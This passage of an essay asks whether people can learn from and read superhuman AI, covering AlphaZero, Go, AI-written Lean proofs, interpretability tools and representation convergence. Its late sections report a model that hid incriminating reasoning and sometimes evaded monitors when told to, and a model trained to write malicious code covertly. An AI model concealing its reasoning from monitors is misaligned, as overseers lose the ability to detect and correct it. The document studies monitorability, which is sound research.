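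Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing a queen, so the new part was how AlphaZero combined them. Learning this combination is a much smaller step than a monkey would need to take to acquire the concept of an electron. But the grandmasters learned from examples alone, without names or definitions for the concepts, and the researchers doubt that their own descriptions fully capture them. People may therefore be able to learn a concept from a machine before anyone can put it into words, but it is hard to tell whether they have learned the same concept the machine uses.

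The 2023 version also describes a failure. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before a lesson on gaining space while behind in material, but missed a similar move afterwards, rejecting it because Black could try to hold on to an extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that people learn rules of thumb about material and king safety, and then find it hard to give those rules less weight.

### Go after AlphaGo

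Chess players have had strong programs since the 1990s, but they arrived suddenly in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. Other superhuman programs followed within about a year.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's best move. By this measure, human play improved little for the first 66 years and then improved quickly.

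Players also departed from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had recorded before. The table compares these novel moves with all other moves on the researchers' index of quality, with other moves from before AlphaGo set at zero.

| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
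| Novel moves | −0.61 | 0.50 | 1.11 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional who tried something new usually paid for it. Afterwards, novel moves were nearly as good as the rest.

Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues tested for that. They found improvement even among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also responded better after an opponent departed from the program's recommended moves, when a memorised sequence would have been useless.

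These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. Players may still have memorised local patterns, because a sequence in a corner can be familiar even when the full position is new. Shin and colleagues looked only at the first 60 moves because earlier work had found that players learned from AI mainly there. If players had fully absorbed the programs' judgement, it should have helped them later in the game as well. The improvement probably came from both understanding and memory, but the study doesn't show how much came from each.

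### Lean and the proofs of 2026

A game program recommends a move without giving a reason, whereas a mathematical proof is supposed to contain the reasons. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs that experts hadn't found.

Many of these proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone states the theorem in Lean and derives it from definitions and earlier theorems, and a computer checks that each step follows. Somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so it treats 2 − 3 as 0. Someone who forgot this could prove a theorem about a different kind of subtraction from the one they intended.

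Progress was fast. Earlier in the year, Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that public models had begun to prove minor theorems that working mathematicians could use. Then an OpenAI model solved a puzzle that had been open for eight decades. The Washington Post quoted the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling the solution "spectacular". On 1 August OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, on problems that had been open for at least ten years. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the total length as 249 pages.

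The most famous claim came on 8 September and concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that such a flow can break down, along with a Lean version. In the proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. This is enough for two of the institute's four versions of the problem, but it doesn't settle whether a flow can break down without an outside force.

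The proof is probably correct but hasn't been officially accepted. In the NPR report mentioned earlier, mathematicians said they believed it but had learned little from it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. But TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) noted a day after the announcement that the institute hadn't accepted the proof, and press reports in October still called it a proposed solution. OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize.

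On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, including claimed proofs of several well-known conjectures. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one, and revised 14 others. The proof checker Lean catches errors like this, but only about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the independent group of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings.

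Mathematicians worry about more than errors. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that they also doubt whether they can review so many papers quickly, and whether the proofs are clear enough for others to understand and build on. If each manuscript took an expert a month, one expert would need 60 years to review them all, and a hundred would need about seven months.

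Fields Medalist Akshay Venkatesh raised a different concern months before these releases, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). He said mathematicians who rely on AI might lose direct experience of understanding mathematics. This could happen even if every proof were correct and readable.

### Long proofs and strange ideas

People may struggle with a machine's proof because it is long or because its ideas are strange. Only strange ideas would suggest that the machine has concepts people can't acquire.

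Length is a familiar problem in mathematics. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post that some of his past proofs were mentally taxing because he had to keep so many things in mind and make them fit together. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long, but mathematicians have coped with much more. The classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. The ten August results average about 25 pages, which is normal for a research paper.

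So far there is little sign of ideas that people can't grasp. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes the main idea of the Navier–Stokes proof in a few sentences. A vortex spirals towards a centre and stretches along its axis, getting narrower and faster. Several quantities in the equations become enormous but cancel one another exactly, so the outside force can stay smooth. A reader can picture this without being able to follow the calculations behind the cancellation.

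People were also already close to some of these ideas. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems. OpenAI acknowledges that they were first with a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Their work wasn't purely human, because they had used AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. If that data did help, some of the ideas in the machine's proof may have come from people.

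A proof can also be short and use only familiar ideas, yet leave readers wondering how anyone thought of it. For the August results, OpenAI published the model's reconstruction of how it found each proof, which Willison (2026) called "a decent level of transparency". For the October release, it published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 groups, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Summaries like these may help a mathematician use the same approach elsewhere, even if they don't accurately describe what happened inside the model.

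Lean limits how strange a proof can be, because every new concept must be defined in terms of earlier ones, whose definitions a person could look up. AlphaZero's concepts are directions in a network and have no such definitions. A mathematician might still trace a Lean definition back to its foundations and have no idea why it was useful.

### Why these may be the easiest cases

It is easier to learn from machines in chess, Go and mathematics because people can tell when the machine is right. If a grandmaster doubts one of AlphaZero's moves, they can play on from that position against a strong program and see who wins. If a machine recommended an unusual way to run a country's schools, the results might take 20 years to appear, and people would still argue about what had caused them. People who can't tell whether a machine's advice is good have little reason to give up a rule of thumb that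 has worked before.

The subject matter is also familiar, since AlphaZero's concepts are all about 32 pieces on 64 squares, moving by rules that people invented. The mathematical models learned from human writing, so their concepts should be mostly human. AlphaZero is therefore better evidence that a mind can develop without human examples and still be partly intelligible to people, though only in a domain as small as chess.

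Reports of success are also selective. The chess study filtered out whatever the student network couldn't learn. OpenAI chose its 722 manuscripts from work on about 4,000 problems, and Willison noted that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had tried before publishing the ten August results. If a machine had insights that nobody could recognise, they wouldn't appear in any of these collections.

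For their chess study, Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004% of those with international rankings, because they suspected that only people at the limits of human knowledge could learn what lay just beyond it. An ordinary club player might need many intermediate lessons first. Nobody has tested whether such a series would work, though people would depend on something like it if a machine were as far ahead of grandmasters as grandmasters are ahead of club players.

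## Whether the inner workings of capable networks can be read

Researchers had to find AlphaZero's concepts inside the network, as directions in its activity, before anyone could teach them to grandmasters. Others have looked for concepts in the same way in language models, where there is far more to interpret.

### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a network's state is a long list of numbers, which you can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space, so the state shifts one way when the text is about spiders and another when it is about France. A simple way to find the spider direction is to average the states over many texts about spiders and subtract the average over texts about other things.

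This shows only a correlation, as with the human concepts in AlphaZero. To test whether a direction affects the network's answer, researchers change the network's internal state along that direction, run the rest of the computation, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for directions linked to words the model might say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the state **h** would affect the model's final state, both at the current word and at later ones, and averaged this over a thousand texts:

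**J** = average of ∂**h**(final) / ∂**h**(layer).

Combining **J** with the model's rule for turning its final state into words gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the state in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to output "spider" now or later. To read a state, the researchers list the words whose directions best match it. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

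One test used the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete it, the model has to get from webs to spiders, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. The researchers then measured how much of the state lay along "spider" and how much along "ant", and exchanged the two amounts. With made-up numbers, a state of

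5 × spider + 1 × ant + everything else

would become

1 × spider + 5 × ant + everything else.

The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers also swapped the answers directly, to check whether the spider direction already contained some of the number 8, in which case swapping the animals would just have put in a different answer. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model worked out the animal first and then the number of legs. On 50 questions of this type, the swap produced the predicted answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

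### What the words leave out

Typically about 25 word directions are active at once, and they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the network's state. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows little more than the next word.

Much of the reasoning depends on that small part, however. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues found a direction for the unspoken step by averaging, without using the lens. They split this direction into a part made of word directions, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder, then repeated the swap with each part.

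| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The part made of word directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word part held fixed | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the word directions, but other tasks hardly depend on them. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

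The model also broke lines of text at the right width, though no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them altered the length the model reported. So the model can use the same information in different forms, only some of which are visible through the lens.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at every position, across a wide band of layers. Accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model did about as well as before on multiple-choice exam questions and at judging whether a text was positive or negative. A model can therefore pass many tests using processes that this method doesn't reveal.

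The researchers compare the word directions to the small share of brain activity that people can report, which some neuroscientists explain by a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can access. Anthropic was studying its own models, but two leading neuroscientists of the workspace theory, Dehaene and Naccache, examined the work before it came out. They describe in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) how their questions led to changes.

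The lens's main limitation for the comparison with superhuman minds is that it describes every state in words people already have. A concept with no human name could show up only as a mixture of related words, if at all. Gurnee and colleagues had a mild version of this problem with small numbers, where swaps often failed. They couldn't tell whether the model handled the numbers outside the readable part or had number concepts that didn't match the number words. Finding human concepts with this tool is therefore poor evidence that a network has no others.

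### Why different minds might share concepts

There may be a more general reason to expect familiar concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, proposed that many kinds of mind would learn roughly the same concepts because the physical world favours them. He divided the hypothesis into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away from the system.
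2. People's everyday concepts are these summaries.
3. A wide variety of minds would learn and use about the same ones.

His example for the first claim is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy. Tiny uncertainties about the balls' positions grow until nobody can predict where any ball will be. The number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box don't change, so those three numbers are the useful summary.

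A more capable mind could measure the balls more precisely, but if errors double every second, measuring a million times more precisely extends a prediction by only about 20 seconds, since 2²⁰ is about a million. That mind would still need the same three numbers as everyone else.

The hypothesis is less reassuring about systems whose details persist. A summary of a living cell might need 10,000 quantities, which is far shorter than a list of all its atoms but still too long for anyone to keep in mind. So even in a world that "abstracts well", as Wentworth puts it, a machine and a person could need different concepts to deal with it.

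Wentworth presented the hypothesis as something to test, and admitted that the tools for testing it didn't exist yet. *Natural Abstractions*, a later review of his programme, formally proved several of its theoretical results but criticised its progress and methods.

### Do networks agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues, similarly to Wentworth's third claim, that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It attributes this convergence to larger networks and more varied data. A photograph of a dog and its caption both come from the same dog, so a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text should come to organise the world in similar ways.

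The test used 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, a vision network found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the share of entries that match between the two lists. Better language models tended to score higher, but the scores were low. One pair of networks scored 0.135, or between one and two matches in ten. Chance would give about one in a hundred.

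*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two biases in comparisons of networks' internal states. On some measures, networks whose states are longer lists of numbers look more alike even when they have nothing in common. The second bias arises because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks allow 1,600, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a close match by chance.

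To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures and repeated the whole comparison many times. If τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles beat, a raw score *s* above τ becomes

(*s* − τ) / (1 − τ),

and anything lower becomes zero. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 would shrink to 0.17.

After this correction, most of the trend in measures of the overall arrangement disappeared. For one common measure, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Better networks are therefore more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how close they place them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that the measures also differ in what they compare, so the contrast may not simply be between local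 and overall structure.

With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may select the same neighbour because there is no better match, so a larger collection makes a tougher test. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compares the neighbours selected by one vision network and one language model from up to 15 million pictures.

| Size of the collection | Matches among the ten nearest | Same single nearest item |
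|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With a larger collection to choose from, the vision network might match a car with another in the same pose, while the language model might match it with a car of the same model in any pose. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed about the same at every collection size. The networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the difference.

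*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because the ten nearest items out of millions are much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. That is true, and Koepke and colleagues accept that the larger collection tests finer distinctions. But two vision networks, or two language models, still agreed on 35–62% of neighbours in the larger collections, so the test isn't impossibly strict.

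They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. These models do better on the tests than older models but are no closer to the vision network. The trend partly continued on two older tests of everyday language.

Models can agree about which things are similar without reasoning in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they were alike mainly in how they processed the question. They were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Networks with random parameters were even more alike than trained ones, so part of the similarity comes from a shared design. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of the measured agreement may be accidental correlation.

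The language models had also learned from text written by people, so they might share human categories even if the physical world didn't favour those categories. A better test of Wentworth's third claim would need networks that had learned about the world from something other than human photographs and writing.

### Vision models that became less like people

The most accurate vision networks are no longer the most like human vision, as we would expect them to be if all good minds converged. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks that name the object in a photograph with recordings from neurons in the part of a monkey's brain that recognises objects. Up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, more accurate networks predicted the neurons' responses better, and the best explained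 about half of the variation in them. Above 70%, the match got worse as accuracy rose.

They compared hundreds of networks with a second set of recordings and found the same reversal. Four of these networks beat people at naming the objects, but one of them, from 2023, matched the monkeys' neurons no better than a network from 2019.

The researchers also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. Agreement again peaked and then fell as accuracy rose. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (Linsley and Serre, 2023) had already reported the start of this decline. Accurate networks often relied on backgrounds, textures and even watermarks.

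So greater accuracy can come from methods less like ours, but those methods can still be intelligible. Anyone can understand that a network is using a watermark once a map of the picture shows it. Statistical patterns spread over a whole picture would be harder to explain, and Linsley and colleagues describe many of the networks' strategies as inscrutable. But they measured how much the networks differed from people and did not measure how hard it was for people to learn what the networks were doing.

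### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. It is mostly in ordinary language because the models learned to write from human text. Models also need this written reasoning for long calculations, because a standard model does a fixed amount of processing for each token and has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

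Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues fit this explanation. Removing the word directions hurt the model's performance on school maths much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer immediately. Writing out the steps seems to replace some of what the model would otherwise have to keep in its internal state.

Neither reason guarantees that the text is complete or honest, or that it will stay readable. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including several OpenAI researchers, warned that this opportunity to monitor AI could be lost. According to Gizmodo, they called written reasoning valuable for this purpose but "fragile."

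A year later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from its reasoning, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. According to The Stack, the model's documentation calls the decrease "substantial" and reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

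OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade the monitors. It also saw no sign that Astra was hiding messages in innocent-looking text, and its evaluations suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as it flagged Sol. That is encouraging if the monitor was equally good at catching misbehaviour in both models. But if it relied partly on their written reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning revealed less.

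Changes in design could make written reasoning less necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers several times so they can do more processing before writing each token. Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until none of a model's reasoning steps were readable. They said the design hadn't necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard.

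OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to examine models besides reading what the models write. The Jacobian lens is one candidate. When Gurnee and colleagues used it on a model deliberately trained to write malicious code, words such as "secretly" and "trick" appeared. But the researchers knew from the training what kind of intention to look for, and finding an unexpected one would be harder.

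### Capability, size and training

Astra is more capable than Sol and harder to monitor, but comparing them can't show whether greater capability makes networks more opaque. Companies change many things between models, and Astra reportedly also has a new design. Greater capability may still directly make monitoring harder, because a model that is better at controlling what it writes can reveal less, even if all its concepts are familiar.

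There is little evidence that size alone makes networks harder to read. The swaps worked better on Sonnet and Opus than on the smaller Haiku, though these models may also differ in training. Linsley and colleagues found that neither the number of parameters nor the number of layers explained which of the more accurate vision networks matched the monkeys' neurons better. The general type of design and the variety of the training data did not explain it either.

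The evidence is strongest for the effect of training, because researchers have deliberately changed training and observed the results. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked, the networks used features more like those people use and better predicted how monkeys' neurons respond. Similarly, OpenAI found that training a model to convince a small verifier kept its solutions to school arithmetic problems readable.

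The evidence so far links opacity more clearly to how people train a network than to its size, and nobody has separated the effect of capability from those of training and size. Developers therefore have some control over whether people can read their systems, but the loss of accuracy in the arithmetic experiment suggests that making a network readable may also make it less accurate.
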